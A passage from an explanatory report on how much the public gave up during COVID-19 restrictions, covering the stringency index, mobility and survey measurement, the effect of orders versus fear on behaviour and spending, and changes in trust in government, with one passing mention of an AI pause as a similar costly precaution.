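# Public willingness to bear costs against a catastrophic threat during COVID-19

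## What were people asked to bear, and how is willingness measured?

The COVID-19 pandemic began in the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019 and reached almost every country within a few months. Until vaccines arrived, the main defence was keeping people apart. Governments did this through restrictions, which were rules or official advice that limited contact, movement or business to slow infection. The most severe restriction was the lockdown, a legal order to stay at home except for listed purposes. Billions of people lived under such rules in 2020, and researchers tracked their behaviour and opinions in great detail. This research provides a large body of evidence on how much a public will give up to hold off a catastrophe. It is also relevant to other precautions that would require sacrifices, such as an AI pause, a temporary halt to developing more capable AI systems.

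### From the first lockdowns to the end of the rules

The Chinese government sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020 and reopened it on 8 April. Italy confined its whole population, about 60 million people, from 9 March, and India ordered 1.3 billion people to stay at home on 24 March. Hale, Angrist and colleagues coded the policies of more than 180 countries in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)* and found that most governments imposed strict rules within the same two weeks in mid-March. Most countries did so before their tenth death from the disease, so governments were probably responding to one another as much as to conditions in their own hospitals.

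This uniformity did not last. By the end of December 2020, about 80 percent of countries had relaxed their workplace closures at some point, and 40 percent of all countries had then tightened them again. Hale, Petherick and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in government responses to COVID-19*, describe two broad strategies. Some governments, many of them in East Asia and the Pacific, tried to suppress the virus altogether and ordered people to stay home at lower and lower case numbers. Other governments tended to let each wave rise further than the last before they ordered people to stay home again.

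A few countries were offering vaccines to priority groups by the end of 2020, and nearly all were by June 2021. As vaccines became available, restrictions began to depend on vaccination status. Israel introduced a "Green Pass" in March 2021 that gave more freedom to people with two doses, and in November Austria ordered only unvaccinated people to stay at home. By August 2022, 140 countries had at some point set different rules for vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Average strictness fell steadily through 2022, although China kept its zero-Covid controls until December.

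The costs were of several kinds and fell very unevenly. Lost income is the easiest to count. An office worker who could work from home might lose no money, while a street trader lost the day's takings. Grépin, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the truth*, surveyed people by phone in late 2020 and asked whether anyone in the household had lost a job, closed a business or had farm work disrupted in the past year. A third of Kenyan respondents reported such a shock, compared with a tenth in Nigeria and 3 percent in Bangladesh. The question did not separate the effect of restrictions from that of the virus or of ordinary bad luck.

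Isolation was hardest on people who lived alone and on care-home residents whose families could not visit. Children lost schooling. Everyone under a lockdown lost liberties that democracies rarely restrict in peacetime, such as the freedom to leave the house without a reason. Hospitals also postponed operations and screening, and some patients stayed away out of fear, so some of the harm to health appeared only later.

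### Compliance, support and trust

Compliance, support and trust in government are easy to confuse when discussing "willingness". Compliance is whether people's behaviour follows the restrictions. Support is whether people want the government to impose or keep a restriction. Trust in government is a belief about the people in charge, for instance that they are competent or honest.

A person can show compliance, support or trust without the others. A waiter whose restaurant has been closed by order may comply by staying at home all day, yet think the order absurd. A cleaner may support a lockdown but keep working in private houses, against the rules, because the rent is due. Someone who distrusts the government, believing that ministers lied about the danger, may want much stricter rules than those ministers propose. A parent may trust the health minister and still object to closing the schools.

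A fall in visits to shops is evidence about compliance and an approval poll is evidence about support, so neither can replace the other.

### The Oxford index of strictness

Judging compliance requires knowing what the rules demanded. The usual measure of the rules is the Stringency Index from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, the project behind both papers by Hale and colleagues. Its volunteers read government announcements and news reports and coded the rules in force each day. The index is the simple average of nine scores, listed in Our World in Data's *What is the COVID-19 Stringency Index?* (2021). They cover school closures, workplace closures, cancelled public events, limits on gatherings, closed public transport, stay-at-home requirements, public information campaigns, limits on internal movement, and international travel controls.

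Each score runs from 0 to 100. Coders place a policy on a ladder of steps and take off half a step if the rule covers only part of the country. For any policy in force, the score is

score = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

where v is the step, N is the top step, F is 1 if the ladder distinguishes local from national rules (otherwise 0), and f is 1 if the rule is national. On a three-step ladder, the second step scores 67 when it applies nationwide and 50 when it applies to one region.

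The method is transparent but crude. A complete ban on public events adds as much to the index as the strictest confinement to the home. The British and French stay-at-home orders of spring 2020 are coded at the same level, although only French residents had to submit a form before going out. Where a mild national rule and a strict local one coexist, coders record the strict one, so a single locked-down city can raise the score of a large country. The equal weighting seems to do little harm, since the results correlated with the simple index at 0.98 when Hale and colleagues used a statistical model to set the weights.

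Once rules differed by vaccination status, a single number could no longer describe everyone. In France, the scores for vaccinated and unvaccinated people were at one stage 52 points apart, and Hale and colleagues began to publish separate versions of the index. No version measures how well governments enforced their rules or whether people obeyed them.

### Phones, contact surveys and questionnaires

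Much of the evidence on behaviour comes from mobility data, anonymised phone-location records that show how often people visit shops, workplaces and other places. The best-known series, Google's, covered groceries and pharmacies, parks, transit stations, retail and recreation, workplaces, and homes. According to Google's *Mobility Report CSV Documentation*, each daily figure is the percentage change from a baseline, the median for the same weekday between 3 January and 6 February 2020. A workplace reading of minus 40 on a Tuesday therefore means that workplace visits were 40 percent below those on a typical Tuesday just before the pandemic.

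That baseline falls in the northern winter, so parks in Europe would look busy by June under almost any rules. Google also warns that a public holiday can look like a response to the virus. It advises against comparing countries and urges caution with periods longer than six months, because people move house and Google's classification of places changes. The six-month limit makes it harder to tell from the data whether people tired of complying.

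Phone data also cover some people less well than others. Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, checked this for SafeGraph, whose data on about 47 million American devices was used in much pandemic research. They used North Carolina's voter rolls, which show how many people voted in the 2018 election and their age and race. They matched about 540,000 voters to 558 polling places and compared the true turnout at each place with the visits SafeGraph had recorded. Coverage was worse where voters were older or less white, and those groups faced a higher risk from COVID-19.

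Timing is another source of error, because phones record locations mostly when people use certain apps. Sanchez, Gibbs and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys*, compared pre-pandemic phone records from 11 American cities with a national survey of how people spend their days. The two sources diverged by hour and income group. Correcting for this barely changed citywide averages of how much income groups mixed in shops, restaurants and gyms, but it made more difference for particular places and quiet hours. Broad averages from phones are probably more reliable than fine detail, though many pandemic studies did not even correct for under-represented groups.

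A deeper problem is that people can move around without breaking the rules. Dang and Jia (2023), in *Validity issues in measures of COVID-19 preventive behaviours*, point out that a person can go out often while wearing a mask and keeping two metres from everyone. They consider mobility a good sign of non-compliance during a full lockdown but a poor one under partial rules. Mobility is also a doubtful sign of willingness at any time, because people may stay home only because places such as cinemas have closed.

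Contact surveys come closer to measuring what spreads a virus. In CoMix, a European study, participants reported the people they had recently met. *The influence of COVID-19 risk perception and vaccination status* relates these counts to people's sense of danger and to vaccination, and uses the Oxford index to measure the rules. The counts depend on participants' memory and on who agrees to take part, and they do not show which meetings broke a rule.

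An even simpler method is to ask people whether they comply. *Social distancing in America*, for example, used seven questions on keeping six feet away from neighbours, colleagues, shoppers and others, each answered on a scale from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"). In May 2020 the average for distancing from people outside the household was 6.02. Scores this close to the maximum are typical. Dang and Jia cite a survey of nearly 50,000 people in 67 countries in which the average for following distancing guidelines was 8.6 out of 10, a figure they consider improbably high. When almost everyone reports near-perfect compliance, researchers have little variation to explain.

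Opinion trackers ask new samples the same questions about restrictions or leaders every few weeks. Of these instruments, only opinion surveys measure support and trust. Their weakness is that respondents can approve of a measure without bearing its burden. People without children can endorse closing schools, for example, and the questions seldom mention what anyone would have to give up. *The role of race and scientific trust*, a study of American support for distancing measures, adds that the wish to give a respectable answer can distort replies about support as well as compliance.

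### Do people overstate their compliance?

A list experiment is one way to estimate how many people have done something sensitive without asking anyone to admit it. Researchers read a random half of the sample a list of harmless activities and ask each person only how many they have done. The other half hears the same list with one sensitive activity added. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.2, about 20 percent of people have done the sensitive activity.

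Early list experiments in Denmark and Germany detected no clear overstatement of compliance, as Daoust, Bélanger and colleagues (2021) recount in *A guilt-free strategy increases self-reported non-compliance with COVID-19 preventive measures*. However, the technique is statistically noisy, and the German estimate barely reached significance.

A second technique makes it easier for respondents to admit non-compliance. Daoust, Nadeau and colleagues (2020), in *How to Survey Citizens' Compliance with COVID-19 Public Health Measures*, told half of their Canadian respondents that some people had changed their habits in the pandemic and others had not, or could not. This preamble alone raised admitted non-compliance by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Adding the answer "only when necessary/occasionally" raised it by 8 to 11 points, to roughly double the level under a plain yes-or-no question. The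 2021 study repeated the test in twelve countries. Admissions rose in 47 of 48 comparisons, on average by 9 points for going without a mask and by 16 for having friends or family over.

Some of that increase may come from the format, since respondents with more boxes to tick may tick more of them. Daoust and colleagues tested this in Canada by asking about activities that the government had not forbidden, which people had less reason to lie about. The new wording added about 3 points for these activities, compared with about 10 for behaviour that the government had prescribed. The largest increase, for having people over, was also for something that the guidance at the time generally allowed. Overstatement in these richer countries appears real but moderate.

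The gaps are far larger for masks in poorer countries. Grépin and colleagues ran a list experiment in March and April 2021 in which the sensitive item was going without a mask in public. Direct answers overstated mask-wearing by almost 40 percentage points in Kenya, 30 in Nigeria and 20 in Bangladesh. But the two measures do not quite match, because the direct question counted people who wore a mask "most of the time" as compliant, and they could truthfully include going without a mask in their list count. The gaps shrank considerably when only "all of the time" counted as compliance.

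Direct observation avoids this ambiguity. For *Self-reported vs Directly Observed Face Mask Use in Kenya*, Jakubowski, Egger and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 9,533 people in 71 villages and 10 weekly markets in western Kenya. In phone interviews, respondents said they always or sometimes wore a mask on 88 percent of their outings. Observers saw about 5 percent of people wearing one properly and another 6 percent carrying one. Most of those observed were alone and may not have thought of a village path as a public place, but the gap between reported and observed use was still 64 points in the markets. *Evaluation of a national program to distribute free face masks in Uganda* found a similar gap. Even after a free distribution, about 1 percent of people wore masks correctly, while a majority said they wore them at least sometimes.

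These ratios should not be applied to staying at home. *A systematic review of observational methods used to quantify personal protective behaviours* (Davies, Mowbray and colleagues, 2022) found only 48 studies that had directly observed hand hygiene, mask wearing or distancing during the pandemic, out of more than 27,000 papers on those behaviours. It also included 21 studies, most of them older, that compared observation with self-report. Self-reports were up to five times too high in some settings, but nearly all of these studies examined handwashing, mostly by health workers, and none examined physical distancing.

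Self-reported levels of compliance are therefore best read as upper limits. Trends are more reliable if the tendency to exaggerate stays constant, but it may change once breaking a rule becomes common. Comparisons between groups are harder to judge. Daoust and colleagues found similar exaggeration across age, sex and education, whereas in the three-country mask study, differences between groups appeared in the direct answers but not in the list experiment. Differences in candour do not seem to fully explain the differences between countries. In *Comparative experimental evidence on compliance with social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Becher, Stegmueller and colleagues (2020) used a method that concealed individual answers in nine countries and still found wide variation, which was associated with COVID-19 deaths and the strictness of lockdowns.

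### Self-protection and public spirit

Even a perfect measure of compliance would not show why people complied. Staying at home lowers a person's own chance of infection and the chance of infecting strangers. A 75-year-old with lung disease might stay in for two months without being ordered to and with no thought for anyone else. A healthy student who does the same would have identical phone records, but gains little and gives up a good deal, largely for other people's benefit.

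Observations of mask-wearing in Kenya show how hard it is to separate people's motives. About 15 percent of people on public transport wore masks correctly, compared with 2 percent in villages. Jakubowski and colleagues take this as a sign that people covered up where the risk was higher. Self-protection and concern for fellow passengers would explain the difference equally well, and Kenya also enforced its mask rule with harsh fines.

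Evidence of public spirit has to come from cases where protecting others can be separated from protecting oneself, such as the conduct of people at low risk, or answers to questions that state who benefits and who bears the burden. Support for rules is hard to interpret for a different reason. A purely selfish person can favour a rule that binds everyone because it makes other people take precautions, which that person can't achieve just by staying at home.

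## How much did people give up in the first weeks, and did orders or fear drive it?

In the last week of March 2020, British adults met an average of 2.8 people a day, 74 percent fewer than the 10.8 recorded in POLYMOD, a similar survey from 2005 and 2006. The 2020 figure comes from the first round of the CoMix contact survey, which went out the day after the British government announced a lockdown. The survey asked 1,356 adults to list everyone they had touched or spoken to face to face on the previous day (Jarvis, Van Zandvoort and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19*).

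More than half of the remaining contacts were at home, compared with a third in the older POLYMOD survey, so the average number of people met outside the home fell from about seven a day to just over one. POLYMOD's age probably matters little, since a British survey from 2017 and 2018 found almost as many contacts. A bigger worry is that people who were following the rules may have been more willing to answer, which would exaggerate the fall.

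Other countries saw changes on a similar scale. People in Wuhan went from 14.6 contacts a day to 2.0, according to a Chinese survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite. In India, visits to shops and leisure venues fell by 73 percent and visits to workplaces by 57 percent once the national lockdown began, according to phone records in *Associations between COVID-19 Pandemic, Lockdown Measures and Human Mobility*. In the United States, phone records showed about 60 percent fewer visits to businesses by mid-April than at the start of March.

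The CoMix answers suggest that obedience to orders only partly explains these numbers. Of the 271 participants who had planned to go to a restaurant in the week before the survey, 28 went, 118 had their plans cancelled, and 100 decided not to go.

### Two sides of a state line

The effects of orders and fear are hard to separate because a growing outbreak both frightened people and led governments to issue orders. Visits to shops would have fallen around the time of a stay-at-home order even if the order had done nothing. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tried to separate the two effects by comparing American businesses that were close together but under different rules.

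Goolsbee and Syverson used SafeGraph's phone records to count customers at 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries, mostly shops, restaurants, personal services and entertainment, from 1 March to 16 May 2020. They also collected the dates of stay-at-home orders for each county, because many counties acted before their states did.

The comparison is within commuting zones, groups of counties that share a local labour market. In the Quad Cities area, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never were. Elsewhere, the two sides differed only in timing. Illinois issued its order on 20 March, and Wisconsin issued its own the following week. If people on both sides of a state border faced much the same outbreak, a difference in visits should reflect the order.

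In simplified form, the statistical model is

ln(visits) = business effect + zone-and-week effect + β × order + γ × local deaths

The business effect accounts for some shops always being busier than others. The zone-and-week effect accounts for anything that changed across a whole commuting zone in a given week, including the general level of alarm. "Order" is 1 when the county was under a stay-at-home order and 0 otherwise, so β measures the additional effect of the order.

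Most of the apparent effect of orders came from governments issuing them when people were already staying away. When the model includes only the business effects and the order, the order's coefficient, β, is −0.714, which would mean that orders cut visits by about half. Adding local deaths shrinks β to −0.545, and adding the zone-and-week effect as well shrinks it to −0.076, a cut of about 7 percent.

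The order accounts for between 5 and 12 percent of the lost visits, depending on whether its effect is counted before or after that of fear. A business with 100 visits a week at the start of March would have about 41 after the average fall of 0.9 on the logarithmic scale. The order multiplies visits by 0.93, so without it the business would have had about 44, and the order accounts for 3 of the 59 lost visits. If the order is counted first, while the business still has all 100 visits, it accounts for 7. That matches Goolsbee and Syverson's main claim, that legal restrictions explain 7 of the 60 percentage points by which visits fell.

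Several other patterns fit the idea that people were avoiding infection. Visits fell further where more people had died. They fell by over 70 percent at the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry but by about 45 percent at the quietest fifth, as one would expect if customers were avoiding crowds. Visits fell by only 8 percent when an order began and rose by only 5 percent when it ended.

Orders had a much larger effect on where people went than on total visits. Limits on restaurants and bars cut visits there by almost 30 percent and raised visits to food shops by about as much. Orders can therefore cause severe losses for particular owners and workers even when they have little effect on total visits.

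### Danish and Swedish bank accounts

Andersen, Hansen and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison between Denmark and Sweden in *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*. Outbreaks took off in both countries in the last week of February. On 11 March the Danish prime minister announced a shutdown, which soon closed schools, shopping malls, hairdressers and nightclubs and limited restaurants to takeaways. Sweden let most businesses stay open.

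The data covered about 860,000 customers of Danske Bank, a large Scandinavian bank, up to 5 April. For each customer, the researchers added up card payments, cash withdrawals, mobile payments and online invoices. They compared each day's spending with spending in the same period a year earlier, then measured how that gap changed after 11 March. They weighted the Swedish customers to match the Danish ones in age, sex and income.

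| | Spending before 11 March, against reference period | Spending after 11 March, against reference period | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | +2.86% | −25.88% | −28.74 |
| Sweden | +1.30% | −23.54% | −24.84 |
| Difference | | | −3.90 |

If Sweden shows what would have happened in Denmark without the shutdown, the shutdown caused 3.9 points of the fall in Danish spending, or about 14 percent of it, and the rest would have happened anyway. The total Danish drop was about four times the usual fall in a person's spending when they lose a job.

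Andersen and colleagues checked some obvious objections to comparing Denmark and Sweden. The two stock markets moved almost identically, unemployment claims rose slightly more sharply in Denmark, and both governments paid similar subsidies to firms and workers. Before the pandemic, Swedes made less than 1 percent of their card payments in Denmark, so closed Danish shops can't explain much of the fall in Swedish spending.

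Sweden had some restrictions too. It banned large events, allowed only table service in restaurants and advised people to limit social contact. *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle*, which compares official documents from the two countries, describes Denmark's approach as built on laws and Sweden's as built mostly on recommendations. The 3.9 points therefore measure the difference between a strict legal shutdown and a milder policy. Some of the fall in Sweden may have come from people willingly following official advice rather than acting out of private fear.

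The 3.9 points are also a net figure. Spending by people aged 18 to 29 fell about 10 points more in Denmark than in Sweden, while spending by people over 70 fell about 5 points less there. Andersen and colleagues think the shutdown made ordinary shopping safer for older Danes by keeping younger ones at home. That is plausible, but on 16 March the Swedish government specifically advised people over 70 to limit close contact, and this alone could have kept older Swedes out of the shops.

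### What a border comparison misses

In both studies, "fear" mostly means whatever the order does not explain. This includes fear of infection, but also official advice, employers sending staff home, and venues that closed voluntarily. Many American states had also introduced milder rules, such as bans on large gatherings, before ordering people to stay at home. The 7 percent from Goolsbee and Syverson is the additional effect of the stay-at-home order beyond all of these.

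An order also gives people information about the risk. If one county orders everyone to stay indoors, people in the next county may conclude that the virus is closer than they had thought and stay in too. The difference between the two counties then shrinks, even though the order changed behaviour in both.

Elenev, Quintero and colleagues (2021), in *Direct and Spillover Effects from Staggered Adoption of Health Policies*, tested this by adding a third county to the comparison. In Missouri, for example, Ray County adopted a stay-at-home order on 25 March, and Caldwell County, which borders it, followed on 6 April. Daviess County, on the far side of Caldwell, also had no order at first, so the researchers compared both counties with it. They assembled 474 such groups of three counties and followed them for four days before and after the first order.

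Visits to businesses fell by 10.4 percent in the counties with an order and by 4.4 percent in their neighbours, both relative to the third county. Comparing only the first two would have given an effect of about 6 percent, close to Goolsbee and Syverson's figure. Visits in the neighbouring county fell by 5.8 percent when it shared local television stations with the county that had acted, and by 1.8 percent when it did not, which suggests that news of the order caused the fall. *Influence of trip distance and population density on intra-city mobility patterns* reports a related effect in Tokyo, where lockdowns seem to have made people more sensitive to the risk of infection.

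The correction raises the estimated effect of an order from about 6 percent to about 10, which is still a small part of the 60 percent drop. The triplets were more rural than the country as a whole, and four days is a short time. By late March, people across the United States had also seen the news from Italy and the first American orders. If those events frightened the whole country at once, their effect would be the same in all three counties, and no comparison of this kind could measure it.

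### Larger estimates

Zhao, Holtz and Aral (2021), in *Interdependent program evaluation*, tried to measure some of that wider influence. They combined movement data from 22 million devices with data on Facebook friendships between states. A state's own closures reduced movement there by 3 to 4 percent. When all other states locked down, movement fell by a further 8 to 14 percent. On these figures, people responded more to what was happening among their friends in other states than to their own state's closures.

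This estimate is harder to trust than the border comparisons because the other states were locking down just as alarm was rising across the country. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for cases, deaths, unemployment and weather, but these may not capture how frightened people were. Findings on travel between counties also conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that people under stay-at-home orders made more trips to nearby counties with looser rules, but Elenev and colleagues found that trips out of locked-down counties fell.

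Feyman, Bor and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of COVID-19 shelter-in-place orders varied by state*, used Google's data to look for a sudden break in movement on the date of each state's order. They found an average drop of 12 percentage points, with results for single states ranging from a 35-point drop to an 11-point rise. Stay-at-home orders are unlikely to have made people go out more, so some of this range probably reflects other events around the same dates.

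The largest estimates of the effect of orders concern the economy. Gupta and colleagues, whom Goolsbee and Syverson cite, attributed 60 percent of the fall in American employment to state policies, although they could not rule out that the fall had started earlier. According to *Analytical Chapters of the Fall 2020 IMF World Economic Outlook*, a Joint Vienna Institute summary, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists concluded that lockdowns and voluntary distancing each accounted for about half of the economic contraction.

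These studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measure different effects. Where people were already alarmed and partly restricted, one more legal order changed their behavior fairly little. The combined effect of everything governments did and announced was probably larger, perhaps much larger, but nobody has measured it as cleanly. The border comparisons cannot show that people would have given up nearly as much without any government action.

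### Would voluntary caution have lasted, and for whom?

A response driven by fear could fade when the danger appears to pass. Some models of the pandemic build this in. In *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of New York, the strength of people's voluntary response is

1 − exp(−φD)

where D is the number of deaths reported the day before and φ is how strongly people react to them. With no deaths there is no caution at all, and as deaths rise the response climbs quickly and then levels off. This is an assumption of the model, but it shows why fear alone might be an unreliable defence. Caution that brings deaths down also removes the reason for caution.

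Gimma, Munday and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in social contacts in England during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used a full year of CoMix survey data and found that contacts barely rose as the first lockdown eased in the summer of 2020. Among adults under 60, they were about 4 percent higher in June and July than during the lockdown. They rose clearly in August, to almost five a day, which was still less than half the level before the pandemic. Many restrictions remained in force that summer, so the restraint was not purely voluntary. Contacts rebounded much faster after the second lockdown, in December.

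The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2020) found that voluntary caution did more to reduce movement in richer countries, where more people could work from home or live for a while on savings and government benefits.

Within a country, leaving caution to individuals puts much of the burden on those most at risk, who have to withdraw while others carry on. The Danish researchers make this point in ProMarket's *Social Distancing Laws Cause Only Small Losses of Economic Activity* (2020), and add that Danish spending had almost recovered by July while Swedish spending remained depressed. Giving up a few extra points of spending in March may have helped Denmark recover sooner, but the two economies differed in too many ways by the summer for the comparison to prove it.

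### Protecting oneself and protecting others

If fear of infection drove most of the early response, the huge fall in contacts is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it seems. Syverson told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that people take precautions until the annoyance of one more outweighs the reduction in their own risk. That calculation leaves out the people they might infect, so a purely self-interested public would take many precautions, but fewer than would be best for everyone.

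There is good evidence that self-protection mattered. American shoppers avoided crowded businesses most. In England in mid-August 2020, CoMix participants who expected COVID-19 to be serious for them had 4.6 contacts a day, compared with 5.7 for those who did not. This difference is modest, and even the less worried group had far fewer contacts than normal.

People with little to fear gave up a great deal from the beginning. In the first CoMix survey, contacts were 75 percent below the pre-pandemic baseline among people aged 18 to 29 and 74 percent below it among people over 70, although the danger to the older group was many times greater. Only 48 percent of participants agreed that the disease would be serious for them. Even if that 48 percent had met nobody at all, the other 52 percent could have averaged no more than 5.4 contacts each, about half the normal number. So people who did not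 expect serious illness must have cut their contacts by at least half, assuming they had started with an ordinary number.

Concern for others would explain this, but so would the lockdown, which had closed most of the places where young people meet. CoMix also asked participants more directly whether they worried about passing the virus to someone vulnerable. In mid-September 2020, people with this worry had more contacts than people without it, about 5.0 a day compared with 3.5. During the lockdowns there was no clear difference. Most likely the contacts caused the worry, because someone like a care worker or a shop assistant meets many people and has good reason to be anxious about infecting them. The comparison therefore cannot show whether anyone stayed at home out of concern for others.

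Sweden offers a somewhat better test, because young Swedes faced a low risk and few legal limits. According to Andersen and colleagues, low-risk Swedes still significantly cut spending that could expose them to the virus. Public spirit may explain some of this, but young people also had some fear for themselves and may have lost income or had fewer people to socialise with. Young Danes, under a legal shutdown, cut their spending by about 10 percentage points more. In their ProMarket article, the researchers suggest that young people spend more of their money on socialising, know that their own risk is low, or may be less civic-minded. Most young people seem to have been willing to give up something without being forced, and the shutdown made them give up more.

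## Why did trust in governments rise at first, and how long did it last?

In March 2020, while people were giving up time with others and losing income, many came to trust their governments more. Political scientists call this a "rally around the flag" effect, or rally effect, in which trust in leaders and institutions rises when a country faces a sudden threat. The American political scientist John Mueller described the pattern in a 1970 study of presidents' popularity. He required the event to be international, to involve the national leader directly, and to be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused" (quoted in Hegewald and Schraff, 2022, *Who rallies around the flag?*).

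The best-known rally followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, when approval of the American president rose by 35 percentage points and stayed high for more than a year. *'Rally round the flag'* (Kritzinger et al., 2021) reports that most rallies are smaller and last only weeks or months.

There are two classic explanations for the rise. One is that an outside threat strengthens people's attachment to the nation, which the leader represents. The other is that the public hears little criticism of the government in a crisis, because the government holds most of the information, journalists report it uncritically, and rival politicians keep quiet or offer support.

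There was reason to doubt that a pandemic would rally people around their governments. It had no single dramatic moment and no human enemy, and earlier research had found that crises other than wars often produced no rally. Lockdowns also caused immediate, visible hardship, while their main benefit, preventing illness, was invisible.

### The lockdown or the danger?

Between 2 March and 3 April 2020, a polling firm happened to be surveying about 1,000 adults in each of 15 Western European countries. Seven of the countries went into lockdown during those weeks, so some people answered just before their country's lockdown and others just after. Bol, Giani and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support*, compared the two groups, which were similar in age, gender, education and interest in politics. In simplified form, their model is

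support = country effect + β × lockdown + γ × deaths + ψ × days

"Lockdown" is 1 for people who answered after the lockdown began and 0 for those who answered before. "Deaths" is the country's official COVID-19 death count, and "days" is the number of days since 2 March. β is the jump in support at the lockdown, after accounting for deaths and any steady trend over the month.

After lockdowns began, trust in government and satisfaction with democracy each rose by about 3 percent of the full scale, and the share of people intending to vote for the leader's party rose by about 4 percentage points. Closing schools or workplaces had no such effect, and neither the number of deaths nor the passing of days made a significant difference. Bol and colleagues concluded that the danger itself had done little to raise support. They thought people understood that the lockdown was necessary and rewarded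 the government for it.

Schraff (2020), in *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic*, objected to how such models handle time. The term for days lets trust change only at a constant rate, but infections in March 2020 were growing exponentially. Suppose trust barely moved in early March and then rose faster and faster with the case numbers. A straight line fitted to the whole month would underestimate trust in the last week. If the lockdown began that week, the difference would appear as an effect of the lockdown, even if the lockdown had not changed trust at all.

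Schraff tested this on a Dutch household survey from the same month. The apparent effect of the lockdown disappeared once the model allowed for a nonlinear time trend, while the number of infections still predicted trust. Economic worries and trust in other people, which are normally correlated with political trust, became less closely related to it as the virus spread. Schraff's explanation is that shared fear led people to cling to institutions without judging their merits.

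The Dutch evidence is inconclusive. Within one country over one month, infections and alarming news both increase with the date, so the effects of all three are hard to separate statistically. *Dutch COVID-19 lockdown measures increased trust in government and trust in science* (Oude Groeniger, Noordzij and colleagues, 2021) instead compared the change in trust across the lockdown with the change in a comparison group. It found that the lockdown raised trust, especially among people at higher risk of serious illness. Those people had the most to fear from the virus but also the most to gain from a lockdown, so this pattern fits either explanation.

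Evidence from other countries suggests that the danger caused most of the rise in trust. Support for the government also rose in Sweden, which had no lockdown. Hegewald and Schraff cite a study in which support for governments was already rising when the first lockdowns began abroad. The total rise could be much larger than the jump Bol and colleagues measured. In Austria, trust in the government rose by about 20 percent of the scale between January and late March.

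But a stay-at-home order is itself alarming, as the spread of caution between neighbouring American counties suggested, so a lockdown could raise trust partly by frightening people. Trust rose in Denmark, for example, after the prime minister announced the shutdown on the evening of 11 March, before anyone in the country had died of the disease. A survey of unemployed workers, most of them blue-collar, had started two days earlier for an unrelated purpose. Average trust in the prime minister's administration was 4.16 out of 10 among the 852 people who answered before the announcement, and 5.57 among the 1,273 who answered in the following weeks.

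These workers already had little trust in the government, and they had a lot to lose. The share who expected to find a job within two months fell from 52 to 46 percent after the announcement. Yet their trust in the courts also rose, although judges had nothing to do with the shutdown, so the increase looks more like a general rally than a reward for a particular policy. The size of the effect is uncertain because it is smaller and only marginally significant when the comparison is limited to the days around the announcement, and because on 12 March the government also suspended many of its usual requirements for people claiming unemployment benefits.

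### Why the explanation affects the duration

If trust rose because people approved of how their government was acting, it should have lasted as long as they approved, and success against the virus should have strengthened it. If trust rose because people were afraid, success should have weakened it. Once hospitals had few COVID-19 patients, people would have gone back to judging the government as they usually did, and trust would have risen again only when a new wave frightened them.

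In an Italian survey that questioned 1,070 adults three times, people whose trust in institutions increased went on to feel less anxious (Roccato, Colloca and colleagues, 2021, *Coping with the COVID-19 pandemic through institutional trust*). If trust is partly a way of coping with fear, it may reduce the fear that caused it to rise.

If the rise in trust depended on opposition politicians not criticising the government, it should have faded when they began to do so again, regardless of the course of the epidemic.

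### Where people rallied and where they did not

Kritzinger and colleagues followed panels of Austrians and French people from March 2020 into the summer. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in the Austrian government was just below 0.5 in January and reached 0.7 in late March. The exact size of the jump is uncertain, because the January figure comes from a separate survey and the later question mentioned the coronavirus crisis. Trust fell steadily over the next three months.

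The Austrian decline fits the account based on fear fairly well. Trust fell as people came to see the virus as less of a threat to public health, and it fell fastest among supporters of the opposition. Worries about the economy made little difference. But approval of the policy mattered too, since people who came to think the measures were too extreme also lost trust, whichever party they supported.

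In France, trust started at about 0.3 and rose only slightly, even though the French rated the danger to health higher than the Austrians did. Every party in the Austrian parliament backed the lockdown, while left-wing members of the French parliament voted against the emergency law or abstained. More than 70 percent of Austrians also considered their government's measures appropriate that spring, whereas up to 60 percent of the French thought theirs did not go far enough. Fear seems to increase trust in a government only when people believe the government is protecting them.

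The United States had at most a weak rally. *Political Trust and the COVID-19 Crisis*, a report by Democracy 2025 and TrustGov, compares the country with Australia, Italy and the United Kingdom. President Trump's approval rose much less than that of the other three leaders and soon began to fall. In surveys from May and June 2020, only about a third of Americans thought that Trump listened to experts, while majorities in the other countries thought their own leaders did. Democrats were also much more worried about the virus than Republicans, many of whom believed that the media had exaggerated the outbreak. The United States lacked both the shared fear and the quiet opposition that usually support a rally.

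New Zealand provides the best evidence that people were rewarding their government. Satisfaction with the government rose by 1.1 points on a 0–10 scale when the prime minister announced the lockdown on 23 March 2020. Five months later it was still above its level before the announcement, although the first outbreak was over and the government had lifted almost all domestic restrictions in June. A rise caused by fear alone should have disappeared by then.

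Opposition supporters in New Zealand saw the same success, but their approval did not last. Satisfaction jumped by 1.7 points among voters for the centre-right National Party and by 0.7 among voters for the governing Labour Party, who had been more satisfied from the start. National voters were back at their old level after about 60 days. By then their satisfaction with the economy had dropped from 5.3 to about 4 out of 10. Success seems to have sustained approval for longer among the government's supporters than among its opponents.

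### Who rallied most?

As in New Zealand, trust rose more among opposition voters in the Netherlands. Hegewald and Schraff used a survey of 1,832 Dutch people that measured trust in parliament just before the pandemic and again in March 2020. They compared how much each group's trust rose with the number of recorded infections.

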